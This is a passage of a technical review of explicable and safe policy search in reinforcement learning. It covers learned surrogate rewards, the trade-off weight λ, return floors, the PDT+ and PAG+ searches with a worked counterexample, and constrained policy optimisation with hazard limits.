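If the observer gives an action a probability of 0.5 and its result a probability of 0.8, then u is log 0.4, or about −0.92. If the action has a probability of only 0.05, u falls to log 0.04, or about −3.22. The sum of u over a trajectory is the log-probability of that trajectory in the observer's model, leaving out the probability of the starting state. The agent can therefore treat the observer's surprise as a penalty at each step.

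Learning one function is much easier than learning two, especially when both influence people's answers at once. But u doesn't show the reason for the surprise, because an unlikely action with an ordinary result can have the same value as an ordinary action with an unlikely result.

Gong and Zhang write u as a function of the state and action alone, but log T_H also depends on the next state. This makes no difference if each action has only one possible result. When an action can lead to several next states, u has the same value for all of them, even if the observer would find one ordinary and another shocking.

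The agent learns u from comparisons. It shows a person two short clips of its behaviour and asks which is more expected. If U₁ and U₂ are the totals of u over the two clips, the method assumes that

P(person chooses clip 1) = exp(U₁) / [exp(U₁) + exp(U₂)]

The totals for the far route and the edge in case A are log 0.7 and log 0.1. The exponentials undo the logarithms, so the predicted probability that the person chooses the far route is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1), or 0.875. A neural network adjusts u until the predicted answers fit the real ones as closely as possible. To save people's time, the program asks about the pairs for which its prediction is most uncertain.

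Researchers commonly use this formula to learn what people prefer, and only the question they ask is different. If a participant answers "Which do you like better?" instead of the question asked, researchers cannot detect the mistake from the data.

The formula also treats how consistently someone chooses a route as a measure of how probable they think it is. But a person may well choose the far route every time whether they think it twice as likely as the edge or a hundred times as likely, because they aren't answering at random. A program given the same answer every time will keep widening the gap between the two totals unless something else limits it.

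The comparisons also don't fix the level of u. If two clips have the same number of steps, adding 5 to the value of every step doesn't change the difference between their totals, so the predicted answer stays the same. Gong and Zhang argue that because trajectories can differ in length, only one version of u reproduces the observer's expectations exactly. Finding it could require comparing all possible pairs of trajectories, which isn't feasible, so they normalise the learned values to a standard scale. The normalised values may still rank behaviours correctly, but they are no longer in units of log-probability.

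### Bonuses for randomness

The two remaining terms in the score, −log T_A and −log π, become entropies when averaged. Entropy measures how unpredictable something is. It is zero if the outcome is certain and log n if there are n equally likely outcomes. With r_A as the agent's own reward, the policy that Explicable Policy Search looks for is the one that maximises

E Σ γᵗ [r_A + λ(u + H(T_A) + H(π))]

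The exponent t counts the steps, and the reconciliation factor λ is the weight on the explicability score. The formula is an approximation because it discounts the score along with the reward, while the KL divergence includes no discounting.

H(π) is the entropy of the agent's own choices. Many reinforcement learning methods include a term like this to encourage exploration, but here it comes from the aim of matching the observer's whole distribution. Under the best policy, the probability of each route is proportional to the observer's probability multiplied by exp(return / λ). In case A, with the observer's probabilities as above and λ at 2, the agent takes the edge on 37% of runs, the middle route on 27% and the far route on 35%. Without the entropy term, it would take the edge every time.

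H(T_A), the entropy of the environment, gives the agent a bonus for being in places where chance strongly affects what happens next. Gong and Zhang argue that the agent's choices matter less in such places, so its trajectory is more likely to match what the observer expects even if its policy doesn't.

Suppose gusts of wind carry a drone to one of four spots with equal probability. The entropy is log 4, or 1.39, per step. With λ at 2, this adds 2.77 points, so if each step otherwise loses 1 point, the drone would gain by loitering in the gusts. An exact surrogate reward prevents this. An observer who knows about the gusts gives each spot a probability of one in four, so log T_H is −1.39 and cancels the entropy. If the observer is wrong about the gusts, the two terms add up to less than zero, so randomness never adds points to the true KL score.

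However, a learned and normalised u is inexact. If normalising has halved its values, half of the bonus remains, and at 1.39 points per step it still exceeds what the agent loses by staying. The incentive to seek out randomness is therefore mainly a risk when u is approximated.

Hanni, Montaño and Zhang (2025), in *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, drop both entropy terms and keep only the surrogate reward, which amounts to replacing the KL score with the average log-probability. They acknowledge that this produces a narrower range of trajectories than the KL score would. In the cliff example, their version favours the agent that always takes the far route over the one that randomises. That seems the better choice for an agent near a hazard.

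### The reconciliation factor

Whichever score they choose, most researchers combine it with the agent's return by simple addition:

total = return + λ × explicability score

The reconciliation factor λ sets how much return the agent will give up for one more unit of score. Zhang and colleagues use the same idea with the signs reversed, minimising a plan's cost plus a weighted distance from the expected plan. Sreedharan and colleagues treat explicable planning as having two separate objectives, which they add together for simplicity.

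Addition has an advantage over some alternatives, such as multiplying the probabilities that two sources of advice give to each action. Gong and Zhang describe a case in which one policy gives two actions probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 and the other gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Multiplying these makes the two actions equally likely, which serves neither purpose. A weighted sum takes account of how much is at stake on each side. In Gong and Zhang's navigation tests, this allowed the agent to go against the observer's expectations when following them would have been very damaging.

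The weakness of the sum is that λ has to be chosen. The table shows which route the agent takes at the cliff when the score is the observer's expected return.

| Reconciliation factor | Route in case A (imaginary slips) | Route in case B (real slips) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.06 | Edge | Far |
| 0.06 to 0.27 | Middle | Far |
| 0.27 to 3.7 | Far | Far |
| 3.7 to 16 | Far | Middle |
| Above 16 | Far | Edge |

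The first threshold in case A is the value of λ at which the edge and middle routes have equal totals. The edge route's total is 94 + 50.1λ and the middle route's is 92 + 82.6λ, so the threshold is 2 / 32.5, or about 0.06. Case B swaps the agent's and the observer's returns, so its thresholds are the reciprocals of those in case A.

With a λ of 1, the agent behaves sensibly in both cases. It gives up 4 points to avoid alarming an observer who fears a slip, and it refuses to risk a real fall to satisfy an observer who doesn't. But a designer who wanted the middle route in both cases could not get it with a single λ, because the two ranges of λ that produce it are far apart. In case A the agent has little to lose and the observer cares a great deal, while in case B the agent has a lot to lose and the observer cares little.

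The good behaviour at λ = 1 also depends on measuring both returns in the same units. If the observer's rewards were ten times as large, with everything else unchanged, all the thresholds would be a tenth as large, and an agent with a λ of 1 would take the middle route in case B. This is a serious problem when the score is learned only from people's comparisons, because comparisons don't determine its scale. Hanni and colleagues (2025) similarly object that Explicable Policy Search combines rewards and entropies, which have different scales, and that this makes λ hard to set. In a continuous world, entropy also depends on the unit of length. Recording a drone's position in centimetres instead of metres adds log 100, or about 4.6, to the entropy for each coordinate at every step.

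Task length also affects the choice of λ. Log-probabilities add up over the steps, so a policy with twice as many mildly surprising steps has twice the penalty, whereas a share of labelled actions stays between 0 and 1 however long the plan is. A λ that works for one kind of score, or for a short task, is therefore a poor guide to the right value for another kind of score or a longer task.

The agent never chooses some compromises, whatever the value of λ. Suppose the score in case A is the average log-probability, which is −0.36 for the far route, −1.61 for the middle and −2.30 for the edge. As λ rises past about 2.06, the agent switches directly from the edge to the far route. It never takes the middle route, although that has a higher return than the far route and a better score than the edge. The middle route's return of 92 is halfway between the other two returns, but its score is worse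 than −1.33, the midpoint of their scores. On a graph of score against return, it therefore lies below the straight line that joins its neighbours, and maximising a weighted sum can select only points on or above such lines. *Improving Automated Driving through POMDP Planning with Human Internal States* (2020) notes the same restriction in simulated driving, where the weight balances safety against efficiency.

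The most serious objection concerns safety. In their 2023 paper, Hanni and colleagues point out that a weighted sum doesn't limit how much return the agent may sacrifice. The agent will accept any loss smaller than λ times the gain in score, and that gain can be very large. If the observer gives each step of a ten-step route a probability of one in four, the route's log-probability is −13.9. With λ at 2.8, moving from this route to one the observer considers certain is worth about 39 points. That is close to the 40 or so points the agent would lose in case B by leaving the far route for the edge. A designer who chose λ on a shorter or more familiar task would have had no warning that the agent might sacrifice so much return.

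Researchers tune λ by hand. Gong and Zhang used values from 2.0 to 2.8 in their navigation tests, and suggest that later methods could let the trade-off vary from state to state. Tuning by hand is reasonable in a simulation, where the designer can watch the result and try again, but it is a poor safeguard for an agent that will meet new situations. Even in a familiar situation, the best value may not be good enough. In the 2025 paper, the weighted-sum baseline behaved unstably even at its best setting, a λ of 2.

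Kulkarni and colleagues' planner avoids the problem by using reconciliation search, which looks for the most explicable plan whose cost stays under a fixed limit. The designer can therefore state the largest acceptable sacrifice in the robot's own units. Their formal definition instead adds the distance to the cost with no weight, which amounts to a λ of 1. With a learned distance between 0 and 1, that sum could never justify an extra action that cost more than 1. In the driving experiment, the researchers set the search's cost limit high to allow as many explicable plans as possible, so their results don't show how the search performs under a tight limit.

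## Safety as a floor on the agent's own return

A designer can also rule out large sacrifices when chance affects the results of actions. In Safe Explicable Planning (SEP), Hanni and colleagues let the designer choose a fraction δ (delta), greater than 0 and at most 1. The agent may then use only policies that keep at least that fraction of its optimal return. Among these, it looks for the one the observer most expects:

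maximise Vπ_H(s), subject to Vπ_A(s) ≥ δ V∗_A(s) in every state s

A policy π counts as safe if, in every state s, its expected return in the agent's model, Vπ_A(s), is at least δ times V∗_A(s), the highest return possible from s in that model. For example, if V∗_A(s) is 90 and δ is 0.9, Vπ_A(s) must be at least 81. A safe policy's explicability score is Vπ_H(s), its expected return from s in the observer's model.

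The agent never adds the two returns together, so their units don't matter. Multiplying all the observer's rewards by ten would change the best λ in a weighted sum, but it wouldn't change which policies meet the floor or how the observer ranks them.

The floor has to hold in every state because a run may start anywhere, and because a floor applied only at the start could let the agent use up its whole allowance in one dangerous place. Suppose that in case B, where the slips are real, the agent earns 1,000 points before it reaches the cliff and keeps them whatever happens next. The best total is then 1,090. With δ at 0.95, the floor at the start is 1,035.5, so the edge route passes with 1,050.1, even though the agent falls on nearly a quarter of its runs. At the cliff, only the remaining return counts, so the floor is 0.95 × 90, or 85.5, and the edge route fails with 50.1.

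### Why standard solvers fail

SEP resembles a constrained Markov decision process, a decision problem with separate cost functions, each with a limit on its expected total. Linear programming, a standard technique, would find the best policy quickly if the agent and the observer agreed on the dynamics and the discount, the floor applied only at the start, and the agent could randomize between actions.

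The unknowns in this kind of linear programme are x(s, a), the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The return is the sum of x(s, a) R(s, a) over all states and actions. The objective and the limit are both weighted sums of the unknowns, as linear programming requires. In the resulting policy, the probability of taking action a in state s is x(s, a) divided by the total for all actions in s.

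With two sets of dynamics, each policy has two sets of visit counts. In case B, an agent that always takes the edge route reaches the fifth exposed step with probability 0.95⁴, or about 0.81, in its own model. In the observer's model, it always gets there. The solver therefore needs one set of counts, x_A, for the floor and another, x_H, for the objective, and it has to make sure that both describe the same policy:

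x_A(s, a) / Σ x_A(s, a′) = x_H(s, a) / Σ x_H(s, a′)

The sums run over the actions a′ available in s. Clearing the fractions leaves products of unknowns, so the problem is no longer linear. Hanni and colleagues conclude that the existing methods for constrained problems do not apply.

A cleverer formula alone probably won't remove this difficulty. Li (2025) proved in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* that it is NP-hard to find a single policy whose cost stays low under whichever of two sets of dynamics is worse for it. This means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case.

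The proof uses the well-known puzzle of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. The agent meets the numbers one at a time and has two actions for each. Under the first set of dynamics, one action adds the number to the agent's cost and the other adds nothing. Under the second set, the actions swap effects. The two costs are therefore the sums of the two groups. The larger cost can be as low as half the total only if an equal split exists, so finding the best policy would solve the puzzle. Li also proved that the problem stays NP-hard when the agent can choose actions at random.

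SEP differs slightly from Li's problem because it maximises one return while limiting the other. But a fast method for doing that could also solve Li's problem by trying one limit after another, so his result also holds at least for a version of SEP in which the limit applies only at the start.

### Why there may be several best policies

An ordinary MDP always has a policy that is best from every state. SEP may have no such policy, because the safety limit caps how much return the agent can give up, and giving up return in one state can leave no room to do so in another.

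Suppose an agent passes two junctions on its way to a goal. Its optimal return is 100 from either junction, with no discounting, and at each one it can make a detour that lowers its return by 6. With δ at 0.9, it can make one detour but not both, since two would leave it with a return of 88 from the first junction. The observer's return is 50 without detours, and goes up by 5 if the agent makes the first detour and by 2 if it makes the second.

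| Policy | Agent's return from first junction | Observer's return from first junction | Observer's return from second junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detour only | 94 | 55 | 50 |
| Second detour only | 94 | 52 | 52 |
| Both detours | 88 (fails) | 57 | 52 |

Making only the first detour is better for the observer if the run starts at the first junction, while making only the second is better if it starts at the second junction.

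Hanni and colleagues keep both policies. In their terms, one policy dominates another if the observer's return is at least as high from every state and higher from at least one. The safe policies that no other safe policy dominates form the Pareto set, which is the solution to an SEP problem. A designer who wants a single policy needs another criterion. Hanni and colleagues suggest asking the user, or scoring policies on something else, such as the path's simplicity. If every run starts in the same place, choosing the policy with the highest observer's return from there would also be reasonable.

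### Removing actions that cannot be safe

The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so Hanni and colleagues first remove actions that no safe policy could use. In each state, they keep an action a only if

Q∗_A(s, a) ≥ δ V∗_A(s)

where Q∗_A(s, a) is the agent's expected return if it takes a in s and then behaves optimally.

This never removes a safe policy. Any policy that picks a in s has a return from s of at most Q∗_A(s, a), which is the return if the agent behaves optimally afterwards. If Q∗_A(s, a) is below the floor, every policy that picks a in s has a return below the floor at s.

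However, a policy can pass this test in every state and still be unsafe. At the junctions, each detour has a Q-value of 94 and passes, but a policy that takes both detours earns only 88. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) make the same point in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, using an MDP in which a safe policy and an unsafe one take the same action in the same state. They argue that safety should be defined for whole policies, because it depends on both which states the agent visits and how often.

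A stricter test can prevent small losses from adding up. Hanni and colleagues took the idea of pruning from *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015), which ranks an agent's objectives by importance and lets the agent give up a little of one for the sake of the next. The paper's rule guarantees a limit on the total loss by spreading the permitted loss over all future steps. In SEP's terms, it replaces δ in the test with 1 − (1 − γ)(1 − δ). If γ and δ are both 0.9, each action has to keep 99% of the optimal return instead of 90%.

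That rule would remove both detours, although taking just one would be safe. Tercan and Prabhu (2024) say in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that allowances small enough to provide the guarantee are generally too small to allow what the user wants. Hanni and colleagues instead keep the looser test, then check the return of each complete policy they consider.

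### An exact search

The exact method, PDT+, is a policy descent tree search, and the plus sign shows that it includes pruning. It begins with the agent's optimal policy, which is certain to be safe if any policy is. It then works downwards:

1. Take a safe policy and change its action in one state to another action that survived pruning, as long as the change does not raise the agent's return.
2. Calculate the new policy's return in the agent's model from every state. If it falls below the floor anywhere, discard the policy and do not search beyond it.
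3. Otherwise, keep the policy for further changes. Add it to the list of candidates unless another candidate dominates it in the observer's model, and remove any candidates that it dominates.
4. Repeat until there are no safe policies left to change.

The small world below is simple enough to work through by hand, and is not one of Hanni and colleagues' tests. It has two states, s₁ and s₂, and both models have a discount factor of 0.9.

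| State | Action | Agent's model | Observer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | a | Ends the run with 10 | Ends the run with 1 |
| s₁ | b | Pays 0.5 and leads to s₂ | Pays 0 and leads to s₂ |
| s₂ | c | Ends the run with 10 | Ends the run with 4 |
| s₂ | d | Ends the run with 9.6 | Pays 2 and leads to s₁ |
| s₂ | e | Ends the run with 9 | Ends the run with 5 |

In the agent's model, the best policy is to take a in s₁ and c in s₂, written (a, c). Its return is 10 from either state, so with δ = 0.9 the floor is 9 in both. Pruning removes no actions, so six policies remain.

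| Policy | Agent's return from s₁ and s₂ | Safe? | Observer's return from s₁ and s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, c) | 10 and 10 | Yes | 1 and 4 |
| (a, d) | 10 and 9.6 | Yes | 1 and 2.9 |
| (a, e) | 10 and 9 | Yes | 1 and 5 |
| (b, c) | 9.5 and 10 | Yes | 3.6 and 4 |
| (b, d) | 9.14 and 9.6 | Yes | 9.47 and 10.53 |
| (b, e) | 8.6 and 9 | No | 4.5 and 5 |

PDT+ starts at (a, c) and finds (a, d), (a, e) and (b, c), each a single change away. From (a, d) or (b, c), one more change leads to (b, d), whose return from s₁ is 0.5 + 0.9 × 9.6, or 9.14. The search also tries (b, e) and discards it. The Pareto set contains only (b, d), which dominates all the other safe policies. The observer's return for (b, d) is high because the observer thinks the agent can cycle between the two states indefinitely, collecting 2 points each time.

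Hanni and colleagues prove that PDT+ always finds the whole Pareto set. The proof has two parts.

First, the search can stop at an unsafe policy without missing a safe one further down that branch. If changing one action doesn't raise the return from the state where the agent takes it, the change can't raise the return from any other state. Every policy further down the branch therefore has a return no higher than the unsafe policy's, and falls below the floor in the same state.

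Second, the search can reach every safe policy through other safe policies. Any other safe policy differs from the optimal policy at the top of the tree in one or more states. In at least one of these states, switching to the optimal policy's action does not lower the agent's return. If every such switch lowered the return, the safe policy would be better than the optimal one, which is impossible. Making a switch that does not lower the return produces another safe policy with one fewer difference. Repeating this leads back to the optimal policy, and the search can follow the same path in reverse.

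The order of the search matters to this argument. Hanni and colleagues considered a simpler search that would start from the policy the observer most expects and improve its return in the agent's model until it met the floor. They rejected it because it can miss members of the Pareto set.

### A greedy search and a gap in its proof

Hanni and colleagues offer a much faster method, policy ascent greedy search (PAG+), for cases where one good policy is enough. It also starts from the agent's optimal policy, but it tries to raise the observer's return. It goes through the states and actions in turn, looking for a change that would not lower the observer's return. If the changed policy still meets the floor in every state, the search adopts it and continues from there. It stops when a full pass produces no change.

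As printed, both searches allow changes that make no difference, including replacing an action with itself, so they might never stop. PDT+ needs to skip policies it has already seen, and PAG+ should count only real changes of action.

Hanni and colleagues state as a theorem that PAG+ returns a member of the Pareto set. The two-state world is a counterexample. Suppose the search starts from (a, c) and looks at s₂ first:

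1. In s₂, changing c to e raises the observer's return from 4 to 5. The new policy, (a, e), is safe, so the search adopts it.
2. In s₁, changing a to b would raise the observer's return from 1 to 4.5. But (b, e) earns the agent only 8.6 from s₁, so the search rejects it.
3. In s₂, changing e to d would be safe, but it would lower the observer's return from 5 to 2.9. Changing e back to c would lower it to 4.

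The search stops at (a, e), although (b, d) is safe and gives the observer a higher return from both states. To reach (b, d), the agent has to change both actions at once.

The error is in a step that would be valid without the floor. If the search stopped at a policy outside the Pareto set, some safe policy would have to dominate it. In an ordinary MDP, whenever a better policy exists, some change to a single action is an improvement. The proof concludes that PAG+ would have found that change and could not have stopped. But the full proof in the paper's appendix shows only that the dominating policy meets the floor, not that the policy with the single change does. In the example, the policy with the single change is (b, e), which falls below the floor.

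The result also depends on the order in which the search visits the states. If it starts with s₁, it first adopts (b, c). On the next pass, changing c to d raises the observer's return at s₂ from 4 to 10.53, so the search moves to (b, d), the best policy.

The gap does not affect safety, because PAG+ checks each change against the floor before adopting it. But the designer can no longer be sure that no safe policy is more explicable. It is hard to tell from one contrived example how often this matters in practice. When Hanni and colleagues compared the two searches in the small cliff world, the greedy one returned a member of the Pareto set. Running the greedy search several times with different orders and keeping the best result would take little computation, but it would still not guarantee finding the most explicable safe policy.

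### What the searches cost

Hanni and colleagues timed both methods on a dual-core laptop. They used a small cliff world, a large cliff world, and a cave in which the agent collects gold while a monster called the wumpus chases it. The table shows their results with δ at 0.90.

| World | States in which the agent acts | Policies PDT+ evaluated | PDT+ time | Size of Pareto set | Policies PAG+ evaluated | PAG+ time |
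|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small cliff | 16 | About 149,000 | 90.3 minutes | 3 | 19 | 0.01 minutes |
| Large cliff | 301, in 10 groups | 2,060 | 25.0 minutes | 2 | 27 | 0.4 minutes |
| Wumpus cave | 2,116, in 15 groups | 729 | 42.1 minutes | 197 | 5 | 0.2 minutes |

The small cliff world has 16 states with four actions in each, which gives 4¹⁶ policies, or about 4.3 billion. The search evaluates only 149,000 of them, but it still takes an hour and a half, which is a long time for a four-by-five grid. At this δ, pruning alone leaves roughly a billion policies, so most of the reduction comes from the order of the search and from abandoning branches that fail.

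Pruning helps more when the floor is high. In the small cliff world, it cut the number of policies in the exact search from 8,448 to 2,816 with δ at 0.95, but only from about 169,000 to 149,000 with δ at 0.90. It was much more useful in the cave, where it cut the search time from about six hours to 42 minutes with δ at 0.90.

The two larger worlds were manageable only because Hanni and colleagues grouped similar states and made the agent choose the same action throughout each group. In the large cliff world, for example, they grouped squares by their distance from the cliff and their position in the grid. The methods keep their guarantees if the states in each group should share an action. It is an open question how well they work when this is only roughly true. Hanni and colleagues acknowledge that even with grouping, the number of policies can explode in complex worlds.

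The formulation also doesn't give designers a good way to choose among the 197 policies in the cave's Pareto set.

### The floor at the cliff

In the cliff example, the agent's only decision is which route to take, so checking the floor at the starting point is enough. In case A, where the slips are imaginary, the agent's returns are 94 for the edge route, 92 for the middle and 90 for the far route. In case B, they are 50.1, 82.6 and 90. The observer ranks the routes in the opposite order in each case.

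| δ | Route in case A (imaginary slips) | Route in case B (real slips) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Edge | Far |
| 0.97 | Middle | Far |
| 0.95 | Far | Far |
| 0.90 | Far | Middle |
| 0.50 | Far | Edge |

With δ at 0.95 in case A, the floor is 89.3. All three routes meet it, and the agent takes the far route because the observer expects it most. Raising δ to 0.97 lifts the floor to 91.2 and rules out the far route. At 0.99, only the edge route meets the floor.

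The floor solves one problem with the reconciliation factor. When the score is the average log-probability of the agent's trajectories, no value of λ makes the agent take the middle route in case A. With the same score and δ at 0.97, the agent takes it, because the floor rules out the far route and the middle route scores better than the edge.

However, no single δ produces the middle route in both cases. Case A needs a δ between about 0.957 and 0.979, while case B needs one between about 0.557 and 0.918. The floor limits how much return the agent can lose, but the designer has to know the task well enough to choose that limit.

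### Choosing delta

Hanni and colleagues assume that the designer chooses δ from experience and suggest a way to estimate it. For their small cliff world, they divide the return from the longest sensible detour by the optimal return. This gives a δ of 90/94, or 0.957, so the detour only just meets the floor. They expect unsafe behaviour to earn much less than the detour, so the floor should exclude it.

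This method requires the designer to know in advance the longest detour worth allowing and how much return it would lose. Small changes to δ can also alter the result. Rounding 0.957 up to 0.96 raises the floor to 90.24, which rules out the detour the designer used to set it. In the robot experiment, lowering δ from 0.85 to 0.80 changed how the robot carried out its task.

A higher δ also doesn't always make the agent more cautious. In case A, raising it pushes the agent towards the edge. This is harmless if the agent's model is right and the agent can't slip. But the guarantee depends on that model being accurate. If the observer is right instead, a strict floor forces the agent onto the most dangerous route.

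Song and Marrero (2026), in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, address this weakness in a related problem. Their method offers a decision maker several acceptable actions in each state and requires the total loss to stay within a limit in every plausible model, whichever of those actions the person picks over time. They tested it on treatment plans for high blood pressure, using models of about 32 million American adults who had more than one possible treatment. With a loss limit of 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years, equal to about 11 days in full health, they could guarantee a choice of treatments for 93.6% of these adults. When the same method ignored uncertainty about future blood pressure and cholesterol, it met the limit for only 0.2%. Safe Explicable Planning checks its floor in one model of the agent's dynamics, so it may similarly fail to meet that floor when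 the model is uncertain.

### When returns are negative

If the floor is a fraction δ < 1 of the optimal return, no policy can meet it when the optimal return is negative. Suppose the agent loses 1 point per step, finishing earns no reward, and the quickest route from some state takes 10 steps. The optimal return from that state is −10, but with δ at 0.9 the floor is −9. Pruning then removes every action in that state. Because the floor has to hold in every state, one such state leaves no safe policy.

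Designers often use only negative rewards, like these. They could add a bonus for finishing to make the returns positive, but the size of the bonus then affects how much return δ allows the agent to lose. With a bonus of 100, the optimal return is 90 and the agent may lose up to 9 points, while a bonus of 1,000 raises the optimal return to 990 and the allowed loss to 99. A larger bonus therefore allows a longer detour, even though the quickest route stays the same.

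Song and Marrero avoid this by limiting the difference between the optimal return and the policy's return:

V∗_A(s) − Vπ_A(s) ≤ Δ(s)

Δ(s) is the largest loss allowed from state s. If it is 1, a policy that earns −11 passes when the optimum is −10. Adding the same bonus to every run doesn't change which policies pass, because it raises the policy's return and the optimum equally. A loss limit is also easier to judge than a fraction of a sum of rewards, because it is in the task's own units, such as minutes or life-years.

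Tercan and Prabhu distinguish limits relative to the optimum from fixed thresholds. "At most 20% slower than the fastest" is a relative limit, while "in 30 minutes" is a fixed threshold. A fixed threshold has the clearest meaning, but it may be impossible to meet. If traffic makes the fastest trip 40 minutes, no route meets the 30-minute threshold. A fixed limit on how much return the agent may lose compared with the optimum can always be met if it is zero or more, because the optimal policy loses nothing.

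### A return floor is not a limit on harm

In case B with δ at 0.90, the floor is 81. The middle route has a return of 82.6, which is above the floor, and the observer expects it more than the far route, so the agent takes it. The agent then has a 4.9% chance of falling. The far route carries no risk of falling and is only two steps longer.

By design, the floor applies only to the agent's return, which combines the time spent, the reward for reaching the goal and the penalty for falling into one number. A completely safe route of 17 steps would have a return of 83, almost the same as the middle route's 82.6. The 17-step route is seven steps longer than the far route, so under the floor, seven extra steps count about the same as a one-in-twenty chance of a fall.

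A stricter floor reduces the risk without setting a definite limit on it. With δ at 0.95, a route as short as the middle one passes if its chance of a fall is at most about 3.4%. The permitted risk also depends on rewards that have nothing to do with falling. With δ at 0.90, the middle route can have up to a 5.7% chance of a fall when the goal is worth 100, and up to about 9.2% when the goal is worth 1,000 and the penalty stays the same.

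A designer could make the penalty for falling much larger, which would exclude the middle route at the same δ. But the designer would then have to decide how heavily to weigh harm against everything else in the return, and a fraction of the total doesn't show how much harm that weighting allows. An average can also hide how much the results vary from run to run. Hanni and colleagues mention variability as a safety criterion for future work.

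The method assumes that unsafe behaviour leads to low returns. This is plausible if the designer has listed every serious hazard and given each a heavy penalty. If the reward function leaves out a hazard, such as breaking a vase, the agent can break the vase and keep its full return.

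## Separate limits on hazards while the agent learns

A return floor limits how much the agent can lose overall, but not how often it can fall. In their 2025 method, Safe Explicable Policy Search (SEPS), Hanni and colleagues keep a floor and add a separate limit for each hazard. The agent looks for the policy π that solves this problem:

maximise J_u(π), subject to J_R(π) ≥ d₀ and J_i(π) ≤ d_i for every hazard i

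J_u(π) is the expected total of the surrogate reward u, a learned score for how closely the agent's behaviour matches what people expect. J_R(π) is the expected return on the task, and J_i(π) is the expected total cost of hazard i, such as the number of falls in a run. The designer chooses the floor d₀ and the limits d_i.

The hazard limits matter most when the observer doesn't know about a danger and so expects reckless behaviour. The floor matters most when the observer exaggerates a danger and expects so much caution that the agent would get little done.

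All of these totals use the true dynamics, and the observer's beliefs affect only u. SEPS therefore needs one set of visit counts for each policy, instead of the two that make standard solvers unusable in Safe Explicable Planning. Using the true dynamics also changes which policies score well. In the two-state world, the best policy scored highly because of a cycle that existed only in the observer's model. Under the true dynamics, the agent never follows that cycle and so earns no surrogate reward from it.

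Hanni and colleagues considered two simpler designs. One uses a weighted sum of the return, the explicability score and hazard penalties. The other limits hazards but still adds the explicability score to the return, so the agent can make up for doing its task badly by behaving as expected.

They rejected both partly because weights are hard to choose, citing an experiment in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017). A simulated four-legged robot earned rewards for running in a wide circle and received a penalty for leaving a safe area. With a penalty weight of 1, it incurred huge penalties, and with a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

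### Limits in a constrained Markov decision process

SEPS treats the agent's task as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which has separate cost functions and limits. A policy is feasible if it meets all the limits, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected reward. In SEPS, the surrogate reward replaces the usual reward, and the task return becomes one of the constraints.

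If each fall at the cliff has a cost of 1, the expected cost of a route is the chance of falling. The table shows case B, where the slips are real but the observer doesn't know about them.

| Route | Agent's return | Expected falls | Within a limit of 0.01? | Within a limit of 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 50.1 | 0.226 | No | No |
| Middle | 82.6 | 0.049 | No | Yes |
| Far | 90 | 0 | Yes | Yes |

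If the agent must choose one route and keep to it, a limit of 0.01 falls per run leaves only the far route. A limit of 0.05 also allows the middle route. The agent takes it if the return floor is no higher than 82.6, because the observer expects it more than the far route. Unlike the fractional floor, these limits don't allow more risk when the goal is worth more, because they are set in falls per run.

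However, policies in a CMDP can be random. With a limit of 0.01, the agent could take the middle route on about a fifth of its runs and the far route on the rest, since 0.2 × 0.049 is just under 0.01. A designer who wants to rule out the middle route has to set the limit to zero.

The limits apply only to totals from the start of a run, unlike the floor in Safe Explicable Planning. Points earned before the cliff can therefore make up for the return lost on the edge, but they don't allow the agent any more falls, because falls have a separate limit.

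### One update of the policy

A robot with continuous positions and speeds has too many states for linear programming. SEPS therefore adapts Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a 2017 method by Achiam and colleagues, which trains a neural network policy in small steps and is designed to keep it within the limits throughout training.

At each training step, the agent runs its current policy and records what happens. From these records it estimates how small changes to the network's weights would affect the surrogate reward, the return and the hazard costs. The estimates are reliable only for policies similar to the current one, because the current policy produced the data. CPO therefore keeps each update inside a trust region, a set of policies that choose nearly the same actions as the current one.

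With x as the change in the weights and a single hazard, the agent solves this problem:

maximise gᵀx, subject to

J_R + b₀ᵀx ≥ d₀

J₁ + b₁ᵀx ≤ d₁

½ xᵀHx ≤ κ

The gradients g, b₀ and b₁ contain the rates at which the surrogate reward, the return and the hazard cost change with each weight. The product gᵀx is the predicted change in the surrogate reward if those rates stay constant, and the other two products are the same predictions for the return and the hazard cost. The last line approximates the KL divergence between the old and new policies, and κ (kappa) sets the size of the trust region.

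A made-up network with two weights shows how the limits interact. Suppose a unit increase in the first weight raises the surrogate reward by 3 and lowers the return by 5 points. A unit increase in the second raises the surrogate reward by 4 and the expected number of falls by 0.1. The trust region is a circle of radius 1, so the squares of the two weight changes can sum to at most 1.

| Return the agent can still lose | Extra falls still allowed | Active limits | Change in the two weights | Predicted gain in surrogate reward |
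|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | None | 0.60 and 0.80 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 0.10 | Return floor | 0.40 and 0.92 | 4.87 |
| 5 | 0.06 | Fall limit | 0.80 and 0.60 | 4.80 |
| 2 | 0.06 | Both | 0.40 and 0.60 | 3.60 |

A limit is active if it stops the agent from taking a step it would otherwise prefer. In the first row, the agent takes the steepest step the trust region allows. When only the return floor is active, the agent changes the first weight less and the second more. When both limits are active, it can't make up for a smaller change in one weight with a larger change in the other. A real network has thousands of weights, so the agent could usually find other changes that raise the surrogate reward without using up either allowance.

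In general, the step has the form

x = (1/μ) H⁻¹(g + ν₀b₀ − ν₁b₁)

where μ sets the length of the step. The numbers ν₀ and ν₁ are the prices of return and of hazard cost in units of surrogate reward, and each is zero when its limit is inactive. In the second row, ν₀ is about 0.25, so the agent gives up a point of return only for at least 0.25 of surrogate reward. In the third, ν₁ is 17.5 per expected fall. These prices do the same job as the reconciliation factor, but the agent works them out afresh at each update instead of relying on a designer's guess.

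Hanni and colleagues derive a formula for each of the four cases, which reduces the problem to finding the best value of μ. The agent computes all four and keeps the best result. It then checks the proposed step against its data and shortens the step if the estimated totals would break a limit.

Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how far an update can overshoot a limit:

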